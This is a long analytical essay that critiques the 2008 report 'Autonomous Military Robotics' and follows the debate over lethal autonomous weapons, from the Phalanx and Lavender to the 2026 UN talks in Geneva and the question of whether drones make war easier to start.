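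Pressure to adopt the technology grew over the same period. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported a presidential order to the armed forces and security agencies in June 2026. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions needed an update because people disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was. The definitions affect safety because they help determine which weapons need the senior review.

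Software may also change more often. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported on new guidance, effective 8 September, for what the department calls "Accelerated Mission Software". If AI tools let programmers revise a weapon's code every week, testers will have to repeat their work more often or rely on older results. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

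## Attack decisions without human approval

In 2008, a person usually decided on each attack by a deployed military robot. The operator of an armed Predator could not fire until the target was firmly in the drone's sights and no civilians were in the way. Lin and colleagues call this requirement "eyes on target" and argue that armies should eventually drop it.

*Autonomous Military Robotics* states that the laws of war and rules of engagement generally require a person to see the target, in person or through a camera, and presumably in real time. This overstates the law. No treaty requires a person to watch the target at the moment of firing, and gunners have long shelled positions they can't see, relying on a map or an observer. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and a live view is one way to do that. Rules of engagement may require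 a live view, but commanders can change them.

### The case for letting the robot decide

Part of the report's case is that a drone operator thousands of miles away sees the target slightly late, the command to fire takes time to travel back, and the connection can fail. A robot close to the target has none of these problems. Lin and colleagues expect that such a robot will eventually tell fighters from civilians at least as well as the operator does. The laws of war would then "permit or even demand" its use, and armies could, for moral reasons, stop requiring a human to watch the target.

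Lin and colleagues also argue that armies want robots partly because robots can act faster and on more information than people can, and that armies lose much of this advantage if a soldier has to monitor everything each robot does. They predict that keeping a person in the decision to attack will soon "seriously degrade battle efficiency".

The third argument is that the eyes identifying a target don't have to be human. Engineers program the software that identifies targets, and if they have tested it enough, it is "arguably a proxy for human eyes". The software doesn't have to be right every time, because soldiers aren't always right either.

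The argument from delay supports less than *Autonomous Military Robotics* claims. Suppose an operator approves a strike on a truck, and two seconds later a child on a bicycle comes round the corner. A computer on the missile could detect the child and steer into an empty field. This is a good reason to let a machine cancel an attack that a person has approved, but not to let it start one. An army could require approval from both the person and the machine, which would stop any strike that either identified as a mistake. This arrangement is unworkable only when the connection fails or there is no time to ask the operator.

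The argument that human approval takes too long conflicts with the restraint that Arkin expected of robots. A robot that can risk being shot at can usually wait for its operator, unless other people are in danger, such as a squad under fire or the crew of a ship.

The argument that software can stand in for human eyes leaves out the decision an operator makes after identifying a target, which is whether to attack it. Good software might recognize a rocket launcher because an engineer specified months earlier what one looks like. But the engineer couldn't have decided then whether it would be worth attacking a particular man who is carrying one past a crowded house.

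### The ship's gun and the border sentry

Lin and colleagues point out that at least one American weapon already attacked without human approval. In automatic mode the Phalanx, the Navy's 20-millimetre anti-missile gun, works like this:

1. A search radar detects an approaching object.
2. The computer evaluates whether the object is a threat.
3. A tracking radar follows it while the turret turns to aim.
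4. The gun fires solid tungsten bullets.
5. The system assesses whether it has destroyed the target.

The Navy accepts this because an officer who stopped to confirm the target could lose the ship. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds. If the gun is effective only over the last 1.5 kilometres, it has about five seconds to stop the missile.

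The report defends this use of the Phalanx as a last line of defence against imminent threats, where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. In an earlier chapter, Lin and colleagues add that the gun only reacts to threats and does not search for them. This limits its value as a precedent for a robot that searches a town for insurgents, which often has more than a few seconds to decide whether to fire. Identifying targets is also harder for such a robot, because most of the people it encounters are harmless, while very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at 300 metres a second.

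Even the easier problem has led to mistakes. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. The US Army also adapted the gun to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Lin and colleagues note that a "major concern" there is that fragments of a destroyed missile could fall on civilians living nearby.

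The South Korean sentry robot, the SGR-A1, is a closer precedent because its targets are people. Samsung Techwin developed it to replace soldiers at guard posts in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. It is stationary, with a machine gun that turns to follow a target and colour cameras that can pick out a person by starlight. According to the report, either a soldier or the robot can fire the gun. In 2010, however, a Samsung Techwin spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the robots could not fire automatically at what they detected. The two accounts may describe different versions or settings, but because they conflict, the sentry is an uncertain example of a robot that can attack without human approval.

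The SGR-A1 also avoids the main difficulty, which is telling friend from foe. Lin and colleagues explain that the army presumes anyone who enters the zone is an enemy. That presumption was wrong in October 2012, when a North Korean soldier crossed the zone, got over the fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. A robot that acted on it would have shot him. The law protects soldiers who surrender, so even a sentry on an almost empty border must be able to recognise surrender.

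Neither weapon is evidence that a robot could safely find and attack people among civilians. The Phalanx supports the case for automatic fire at objects when there is no time for human approval, and the sentry supports, at most, the case for automatic fire in a place that civilians know to avoid.

### Double effect and the duty to take risks

Some attacks kill civilians even when the attacker has identified everyone correctly. To explain when this is permissible, Lin and colleagues use the doctrine of double effect, an old principle from natural law ethics. It allows an act that will foreseeably do harm if the act meets four conditions:

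- The act is not wrong in itself. Killing enemy soldiers in wartime meets this condition.
- The good effect comes directly from the act and not from the harm.
- The good effect is important enough to make up for the harm.
- The person acting foresees the harm but does not intend it.

Bombing an ammunition depot may be permissible if the depot is important enough, even when the army knows that the explosion will probably kill the baker next door. It would not be permissible to bomb the bakery so that the town's grief leads the garrison to surrender, even though the same man would die and the war might end sooner. According to Lin and colleagues, the attackers should be happy if every civilian escapes. An army attacking a military base, for example, should avoid the buildings where doctors, cooks and janitors sleep and strike when as few of them as possible are present.

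The philosopher Michael Walzer thought the doctrine was too lenient, because soldiers could say they meant no harm and do nothing to prevent it. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he added a second intention. Soldiers must also try to reduce the danger to civilians and accept some danger themselves to do so. One of his examples comes from the memoir of a British soldier in the First World War, whose unit threw bombs into cellars where German soldiers might be hiding. The men shouted down first in case a French family was there, which gave any Germans a chance to shoot.

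Lin and colleagues ask how much danger soldiers must accept, and find that Walzer gives no clear answer. He does not settle whether soldiers must fight at close quarters when a guided missile would land within a few feet of its target, or how reliably a pilot must be able to hit a target to be allowed to attack from a safe height. Walzer borrows the idea of "due care" from liability law, but that idea does not specify how much care is required.

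Arkin believed that robots could meet Walzer's demand better than soldiers, who are understandably reluctant to die for strangers. A robot has no such reluctance, so it could walk down the cellar steps and look around even if a German might shoot it.

This is a good reason to send a machine into the cellar, but a weaker one for letting it decide whom to shoot, because a soldier upstairs could make that decision just as safely by watching through its camera. An army might also refuse to sacrifice its robots, which cost between $100,000 and several million dollars each, according to the report.

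The doctrine of double effect also depends on intention, which a robot does not have in the ordinary sense. The relevant intentions would be those of the commander and the programmers, who have to form them before anyone knows what or whom the robot will find. A robot that only counts expected deaths could not distinguish bombing a depot from bombing a bakery if the totals were equal. Its designers would have to forbid attacks that achieve their aim by harming civilians, and the robot would have to recognise such attacks. Lin and colleagues don't discuss this requirement.

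### Telling fighters from civilians

Sharkey's main objection was that no machine could tell civilians from combatants. Sensors could detect a human shape but not whether the person was a civilian. The law also gives programmers little guidance. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a member of the armed forces, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A robot therefore has to understand what a person is doing, especially since fighters in many recent wars have worn ordinary clothes.

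Lin and colleagues accept that this is a "complex technical task". The robot would also have to tell active fighters from those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. But they again reply that soldiers find this difficult too. They imagine a robot entering a building where terrorists are known to hide, while a girl chasing a ball runs towards the robot. They think a frightened soldier might shoot her, and that the robot would be less likely to because it has no fear or adrenaline.

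A calm machine would avoid the mistakes that fear causes. But a soldier who sees the ball understands almost at once that a child is playing, and the robot may not. The reply works only if the robot makes no more mistakes than a soldier. Sharkey disputed this, and the reply offers no evidence for it, though it is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection.

The task is also much harder where fighters make up a small share of the people present. Suppose a robot's software recognises 95% of fighters and wrongly labels 1% of civilians as fighters. In a town of 10,000 people with 50 fighters, it would label about 48 fighters and 100 civilians as fighters, so about two-thirds of the people it marked for attack would be civilians. Where half the people are fighters, about 99% of those marked by the same software would be fighters. For nine out of ten marked people in the town to be fighters,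 the software could mislabel only about one civilian in 1,900.

Soldiers face the same proportions, so this arithmetic is not a reason to prefer people over machines. It does mean that a robot's accuracy in heavy fighting is a poor guide to how many civilians it would attack in a town. It also explains the appeal of the report's plan to use robots first in "kill boxes".

Lin and colleagues also consider a proposal by John Canning, a Navy engineer, that robots should attack only weapons and not the people holding them. A fighter who refused to put down his rifle would then be choosing the risk. Sharkey answered that a robot might not be able to recognise a weapon either, and gave the example of a child pointing an ice cream at it. The report concludes that the plan postpones the problem but adds a useful layer of protection. This seems right for artillery and tanks, but the plan helps much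 less with rifles, because people hold them against their bodies and many households in Iraq kept one for self-defence.

### Five civilians for one commander

A robot that identifies everyone correctly might still be unable to decide whether to attack. Rules of engagement tell soldiers to minimise harm to civilians, which Lin and colleagues find too vague to program. They write that a robot may need specific numbers, which the rules do not supply. They ask whether it should hold fire if it expects to kill more civilians than fighters, or even half as many civilians as fighters. They also ask whether it may kill one high-ranking fighter if the attack will also kill five civilians or cause $10 million in unnecessary damage.

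Armies did use some numerical limits for civilian deaths at the time. Marc Garlasco, who had chosen targets for the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, later said that planners needed approval from the defence secretary or the president for any strike they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. The limit determined who had to approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. Strikes above it could still go ahead if the target was important enough.

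An autonomous robot would instead use the number to decide whether to attack. If the limit were five, it would attack when it predicted five deaths and hold fire when it predicted six, without anyone considering the particular case. Arkin's governor had a limit of this kind, which a programmer had made up. A safer design would use the number as the armies did, and have the robot refer any attack above a low limit to a person for approval.

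### What recent wars show

Discussions of these weapons often conflate several kinds of system. For example, The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* reports that armies have already used "AI-assisted" weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. That phrase can cover software that recommends targets to an officer, a drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen, or a drone that finds its own target.

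The best-known example of a system that recommends targets is Israel's Lavender. In April 2024 six intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the magazine, the army knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If the sample was representative, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

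If the officers' account is accurate, human approval alone does little to protect civilians. A person approved every strike, but 20 seconds was too short to catch most of the software's mistakes. This supports Lin and colleagues' doubt that eyes on target is sacred, but it also undermines their hope that armies would let software replace human eyes only after careful testing had shown it to be accurate enough. The officers described an army that accepted a high error rate because the software produced targets quickly.

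The same investigation gave numbers of the kind the 2008 report found missing. Officers said that in the first weeks of the war they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. These numbers would be answers to the report's question about five civilians, but they also show the danger of asking for a number, because a specific limit can still be unreasonable.

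The best-documented form of autonomy in Ukraine covers the end of a drone's flight. The pilot chooses a target on a screen, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures measure how often drones hit targets that pilots chose, so they are not evidence that a drone could choose targets well.

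The Ukrainian method fits the report's argument about delay and poor connections better than anything that existed in 2008. A person still decides to attack, but can't reverse that decision once the drone is on its final approach. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover its last 500 metres, and in that time a soldier could surrender or an ambulance could arrive.

There is much less evidence about drones that find and attack people by themselves. A UN panel reported in 2021 that such weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen anyone without human help, and the manufacturer's chief executive said that an operator had to select the target. Five years later, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, cited activists as saying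 that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in "select instances" but not widely. Campaigners have a reason to emphasise the danger, and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate their drones' abilities when selling them and to play them down after a killing.

Image recognition has improved greatly since 2008, and a modern system could probably distinguish an ice cream from a pistol in good light. But it is much less clear that it could distinguish a fighter from a frightened civilian running in the same direction. Armies do not appear to have published the error rates that would settle this question, so the dispute between Sharkey and the report remains open.

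### A ban, a pause or human judgment

*Autonomous Military Robotics* treated discrimination between combatants and civilians as a technical problem that engineers might solve, and did not propose banning any of these weapons. In *Losing Humanity*, published on 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the requirements of the laws of war, including discrimination. They called on states to prohibit the weapons' development, production and use before anyone built them.

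Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than eyes on target. American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment doesn't require controlling the weapon by hand. A commander may exercise it by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, which then selects the individual targets itself. The directive therefore doesn't ban autonomous weapons, though it is commonly believed to.

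The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons but exempts some. One exemption covers guns that defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden attack under human supervision, as long as they don't select people as targets. The Phalanx closely fits that description. The Pentagon and the report both treat missile defence as a special case, but Lin and colleagues used the Phalanx to argue for relaxing the rule more widely, while the directive keeps the exemption narrow.

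The 2023 revision kept the sentence about human judgment. It was still the American rule in June 2026, when the president ordered an update. It is unclear whether a revised directive had taken effect by the end of the year.

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, called on states to suspend their own testing, production and use of "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on international rules. Like Lin and colleagues, he accepted that robots would not kill out of fear or revenge and might in some respects save lives. But he thought that being killed by a machine might violate human dignity, however accurate the machine was.

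The 2008 report mentions dignity only briefly. Lin and colleagues ask whether handing attack decisions to machines crosses a threshold that must end in catastrophe, and answer that, without more detail, the worry seems to commit the "slippery slope" fallacy. That is a reasonable reply to a prediction of catastrophe, but it doesn't address Heyns's objection, which would apply to a single killing even if nothing worse followed. Still, it is hard to see why a bomb dropped by a pilot who never sees his victims respects their dignity more than an autonomous weapon does. A family might also prefer whichever weapon was less likely to kill them.

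### "Meaningful human control"

The campaign group Article 36 began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it became the most popular alternative to the American wording. The group wanted a person to control each individual attack and to know enough about the target and its surroundings to make a real decision. Someone who approved a strike after a 20-second check of a name on a list would not meet this standard. The standard is therefore stricter than eyes on target in one respect, but a person could meet it without watching a live picture if the weapon was predictable and operated in a small area for a short time.

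It was popular partly because states could accept it without settling what it meant. The UN disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* calls it "a priority for many States".

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and prohibit any use of autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted human supervision and limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies use them. The ICRC repeated the main points after the talks in November 2026, according to A News. ICRC official Cordula Droege said that the aim was to set red lines, not to ban every autonomous weapon.

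Under the Red Cross's rules, a navy could keep the Phalanx, since it shoots at missiles, but an army could not let the SGR-A1 fire by itself. The robot that Lin and colleagues hoped would fight insurgents would be illegal even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The ban would forgo any lives that such a robot might save, but it is simple to state and does not depend on each army's honesty about its own error rates. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how likely the robot is to work as well as Lin and colleagues hoped, and the evidence so far is a reason for caution.

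### The talks in Geneva

States began discussing these weapons under the CCW in 2014. By 2021 they had considered a binding treaty, a political declaration, clearer guidance on existing law, and doing nothing new, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That December, their review conference only extended the expert group's work, without setting a concrete goal, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Some diplomats warned that a treaty among countries that made no such weapons would do little. The ICRC (2021) called the decision a missed opportunity, but was encouraged that a majority of states were ready to give up the most dangerous autonomous weapons and limit the others.

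The UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, moved faster. It adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2023 and others in the following years. In resolution 80/57, it called on CCW members to complete a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees supported a call to negotiate such an instrument. These resolutions have political weight but aren't binding.

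Meanwhile, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the CCW experts had received their first three-year mandate. They were to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. Their draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's characteristics beforehand. Under the draft, then, an engineer's advance work does not make the later choice a human one. Lin and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite when they called software a proxy for human eyes.

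The draft then requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgement", the word the Americans prefer, with "control", the word campaigners prefer. States should limit what types of target a weapon can attack on its own, for how long, over what area and how many times. They should be able to switch it off in time, keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. They should also reduce "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, which the officers in the Gaza investigation described. A Phalanx at sea could meet all these conditions, but a robot hunting people through a town could not. Because the list uses "should" throughout, an army could depart from it without clearly breaking a rule.

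By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on it but had not yet made it public.

The delegations disagreed about the result. At a preparatory meeting later that month, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called it "monumental", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should choose its own methods. It added that such weapons could reduce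 harm, which is also the central claim of the 2008 report. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the text did not require "constant direct human control" during every phase of a weapon's use. Lin and colleagues took almost the same position on "eyes on target", although nothing suggests that Türkiye got it from them.

The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules, and about 100 supported such rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia's procedural objections forced some meetings to be cancelled, and delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on the last night. Some delegates rejected the word "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN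 talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the mandate is for the experts to "develop" an instrument.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, but the Red Cross regretted it. The Secretary-General and the Red Cross's president had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The experts now have until 2028 to produce a text, which any one of the 128 member states can block. Reuters reported that some observers and former officers wanted states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, as states had done for landmines. That could produce a stricter treaty sooner, but probably without the United States, Russia or Israel.

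## Whether robots make war easier to start and spread to other armies

The talks in Geneva are mainly about how armies may use autonomous weapons once a war has begun. Peter Asaro, one of the report's consultants, and the critics Sparrow and Sharkey also feared that such weapons would lead to more wars. Lin and colleagues summarise Asaro as arguing that political leaders lose support when soldiers die, so leaders who can send robots will be bolder about going to war. Sparrow and Sharkey objected that war ought to be terrible, so that nobody chooses it casually.

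*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) describes how this might work in terms of bargaining. Two states in a dispute can avoid war if some settlement suits both better than fighting. Suppose both want a piece of territory, and the stronger would win a war with probability p. If the losses from fighting would equal a for the stronger state and b for the weaker, as shares of the territory's value, the stronger will accept any share above p − a and the weaker will concede any share below p + b. With p at 60% and both losses at 20%, any division that gives the stronger state between 40% and 80% avoids war. If robots cut the stronger state's losses to 5%, it will refuse anything below 55%, including an even split that would previously have prevented war.

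The two states in this example can still reach a settlement, so war isn't inevitable when one side has less to lose by fighting. But the weaker state has to notice that its opponent now has less to lose and offer more. If it does, the robots' owner gets a better deal without fighting, though the weaker state may consider this little better than war.

### The report's replies

Lin and colleagues argue that robots make no difference to whether a war is just. They say a just war must have a proper authority, a just cause, the right intention, a reasonable chance of success and benefits in proportion to its harm, and must be a last resort. For example, a war to seize an oilfield would be unjust whether infantry or robots fought it.

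That is true, but Asaro worried that leaders would ignore these requirements more often, which may well happen even if the requirements stay the same. The reply also isn't quite right about the requirements. If robots reduce the expected deaths and improve the chance of winning, a war that would have failed the requirement of proportionality or of a reasonable chance of success might now meet it.

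Making war easier to start could sometimes be good. The journalist Zach Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu have argued that drones would make states more willing to stop atrocities abroad, and that an army with less fear for its own soldiers could fight with more restraint. The United States stayed out of Rwanda in 1994, a few months after 18 of its soldiers died in Mogadishu. But leaders with worse motives can also use force that puts fewer of their soldiers at risk, so whether the change is good depends on which wars that risk was preventing.

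The report also argues that the objection would apply to body armour, battlefield medicine and longer-range missiles, which all make war safer for the side that has them. Anyone who rejects robots for that reason should apparently reject these too, and perhaps send soldiers out with primitive weapons so that no one starts a war lightly. Lin and colleagues call this position "counterintuitive at best and dangerously foolish at worst".

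This defeats the view that every reduction in risk is bad, but not the more modest claim that some reductions tempt leaders to go to war much more than others. A leader with good field hospitals still has to expect some soldiers to die, while one who sends only machines does not. Air power can have a similar effect. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat, and its members might not have fought at all if they had needed to invade. Accepting the modest claim doesn't require putting soldiers in danger. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that armies have a duty to spare their people unnecessary risk. A government could respect that duty and replace the lost restraint with a different one, such as a vote in parliament before any attack with uncrewed weapons.

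Another reply is that a country might deter war by building a force so overwhelming that nobody would risk fighting it. Lin and colleagues admit that this may be unrealistic and may start an arms race, but they say the approach seems to have worked reasonably well with nuclear weapons. The comparison is poor because, as Walsh and Schulzke point out, nuclear weapons may prevent wars by greatly increasing what a country stands to lose by fighting, while drones reduce it. Deterrence would also only stop other countries from attacking the robots' owner, and Asaro was worried about what the owner would do.

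The report adds that if robots do lower the barriers to war, the effect may be temporary. Even a temporary effect is a concern, because a leader who expects to lose an advantage in five years has a reason to fight now.

Finally, Lin and colleagues say that other countries would not readily give up the technology, so an American refusal would put the United States at a disadvantage. This is a fair argument against one country giving up robots on its own, but it doesn't show that war would be as hard to start as it was without them. Every government that owns robots would face the same temptation. The argument works better as a case for a treaty, and in their pages on proliferation they say that a solution would probably need new treaties.

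### Experiments on public support

The objection depends partly on a factual claim about voters that the report didn't test. Walsh and Schulzke first tested it in early 2015, in a study for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute. They presented the study as a test of arguments by later critics of drones, and nothing suggests that they took the question from the 2008 report.

More than 3,000 Americans took part in the experiment through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen by drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. The attack had one of four aims: striking terrorists, stopping mass killings, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, or saving a government from its internal enemies. About 300 people read each of the 12 versions.

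Drone strikes had slightly more support than ground troops for all four aims. The difference was about as large as that between men and women, and average support stayed between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove". The study concluded that drones might tip a closely divided public but would probably not make an unpopular war popular. To stop mass killings, people preferred piloted aircraft to drones, which poses a problem for Beauchamp and Savulescu's argument.

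The 2018 book repeated the terrorism scenario with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and another 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk. Large shares supported all three kinds of attack, and the differences were again modest.

Another experiment in the book tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else would suffer the consequences. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps had argued that drones create this problem because foreigners bear nearly all the danger. Walsh and Schulzke described to participants a plan to help Iraqi troops hold a bridge against militants. Half read that alternatives to an American attack, such as flying in more Iraqi troops, were likely to work, and half read that they were unlikely to. If drones created moral hazard, people who read about a drone strike should have cared little about whether the alternatives would work.

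Respondents did care about good alternatives, which roughly halved the odds of a more favourable answer about a drone strike (the regression coefficient was −0.666, and e^−0.666 is about 0.51). Good alternatives multiplied the odds by about 0.45 for ground troops and 0.63 for piloted aircraft. However, each figure comes from fewer than 400 people. The coefficients for drones and ground troops differ by 0.125, with a standard error of about 0.28, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of moral hazard.

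Walsh's later work cast doubt on even the small effect found in 2015. People who hear that the army has chosen drones may infer that the area is too dangerous for troops, so their answers would reflect their view of the war as well as the weapon. To avoid this, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, led participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice. In three experiments, support for drone strikes and for ground troops did not differ.

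The public may care more about civilian deaths than about American casualties. Lawfare described an earlier experiment by Walsh that compared a raid likely to cause about 25 American casualties, a drone strike that would probably fail, and a drone strike that would kill civilians. Civilian deaths appeared to matter most. If so, a robot that often hit the wrong people could make a war less popular even though its operators were safe.

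Other surveys have asked about drones in more varied settings. CNAS (2016) asked a representative sample of 2,148 Americans to choose between drones, piloted aircraft, either one, or no strike in seven scenarios, and found more nuanced opinions than ordinary polls convey. Klein and co-authors surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany and found similarities with American attitudes in all three countries. Such surveys would support Asaro only if they showed that people wanted more strikes, not just that they preferred drones to piloted aircraft.

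The experiments give little support to the idea that robots would make voters much keener on starting a war. But participants were judging attacks that hadn't happened yet, while support for the wars in Vietnam and Iraq fell as casualties mounted. By reducing casualties, robots might therefore do more to prolong wars than to start them. The objection also applies to leaders. According to research that Walsh and Schulzke review, American officials tend to believe that the public tolerates fewer casualties than it does. A president who shares this belief may overestimate how much political freedom robots provide, and act on that mistake.

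### What governments have done with drones

According to Walsh and Schulzke, the United States never launched more than four drone strikes a year in Pakistan before 2008, but it launched about 36 that year and about 122 in 2010. The two countries were not at war, and it is hard to imagine an American president sending troops across the border that often. Yet the number of strikes fell to about 48 in 2012, after civilian deaths drew criticism in Pakistan and officials tightened the rules. The drones were no less capable by then, so politics could still restrain their use.

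Two American legal arguments come closer to what Asaro feared. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In June 2011 the Obama administration argued that its operations in Libya, which included drone strikes, did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger of casualties. In November 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its attacks on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. It said drones had carried out most of the attacks and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger any Americans. Both presidents might have attacked anyway, but their administrations used the safety of American forces as a reason not to ask Congress.

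Lin and colleagues wrote that war without friendly casualties would remain a dream even with robots on the front line, and so far they have been right about wars between armies. Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016) that the drones of the time mattered most against opponents who couldn't shoot them down. In 2020 Azerbaijan used drones to destroy a large amount of Armenian armour in Nagorno-Karabakh, but it still lost about 2,900 soldiers in six weeks.

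### When someone shoots down a drone

Drones may also make it easier to avoid retaliation. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, who evaded capture for six days and became a major news story. Walsh and Schulzke recount that the loss of an American Predator drone over Bosnia that August attracted much less attention. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared air strikes in response but called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

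The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg reported in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that American national security professionals playing war games escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

A CNAS survey of 259 Americans asked separately about decisions to send aircraft into a potentially hostile area, to shoot down an adversary's aircraft, and to escalate after losing one's own. Answers differed clearly between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The sample was small and not representative, but separating the decisions is useful because they can have opposite effects on the risk of war.

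Suppose a state flies 10 crewed missions a year along a rival's border, loses 1% of the aircraft and retaliates for half the losses. It will retaliate about once every 20 years. If it instead flies 100 drone missions a year, loses 5% of the drones and retaliates for a tenth of the losses, it will retaliate about once every two years. The figures are invented, but they show how a state could be less likely to retaliate for each loss and still end up in more crises.

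This evidence concerns drones with human pilots, whereas an autonomous robot might fire without anyone having decided to start a fight. Lin and colleagues thought it "exceedingly unlikely" in the near or medium term that robots would start a war inadvertently. That is hard to reconcile with their introduction, which compares fast military systems to the computers behind the 2003 blackouts. If two navies' robots patrolled the same strait and were programmed to return fire, one faulty sensor could start a fight that neither government wanted. The governments could then stop it, perhaps more easily than if sailors had died, but only if each believed that the other had made a mistake.

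### The spread of armed drones

Lin and colleagues expected other countries to copy military robots, as they had copied crossbows and missiles. Copying would be easier if a rival captured one intact. They considered the argument that the United States should develop the technology first because it would then have more leverage to stop the spread and could claim the moral high ground. They noted that every nation thinks of itself as moral, but didn't question the point about leverage. They also worried that the race might extend into space, where even research robots could start a competition for military advantage.

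The prediction was correct, but the leverage had little effect. The United States carried out its first drone strike in 2001 and for years sold armed drones to very few allies. According to Horowitz, Fuhrmann and Joshua Schwartz, only the United States, Israel and Britain had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries had acquired them by 2019, most with help from China, which had begun to export its own.

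Iran and the United States have copied each other's drones. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone nearly intact, and it later displayed what it said were copies. In December 2025 the American military announced that it had sent a squadron of cheap attack drones, based on the design of Iran's Shahed-136, to the Middle East.

The report discusses the spread of military robots only to "other nations", which Lin and colleagues warned might eventually turn them against American forces. Armed groups have since used drones too. By 2017 Islamic State was dropping grenades on Iraqi troops in Mosul from small drones sold in shops, and in January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Lin and colleagues were also thinking of expensive robots that rivals would struggle to reproduce. Many of the drones that spread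 most widely cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and Ukraine alone made more than a million drones in 2024.

People still pilot most of these drones or program them to hit fixed coordinates. But a group that already has the drones needs only software and a small computer to make them more autonomous, and software is much easier to copy than a stealth aircraft. An export ban on complete robots would do little to prevent such upgrades.

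### What a weaker enemy might do

Lin and colleagues predicted that with robots, the United States would win more quickly and decisively, and that its enemies would turn to more desperate methods. They might try harder to get nuclear or biological weapons, or adopt a "poison pill" strategy that would badly hurt the United States but also do great harm to their own people.

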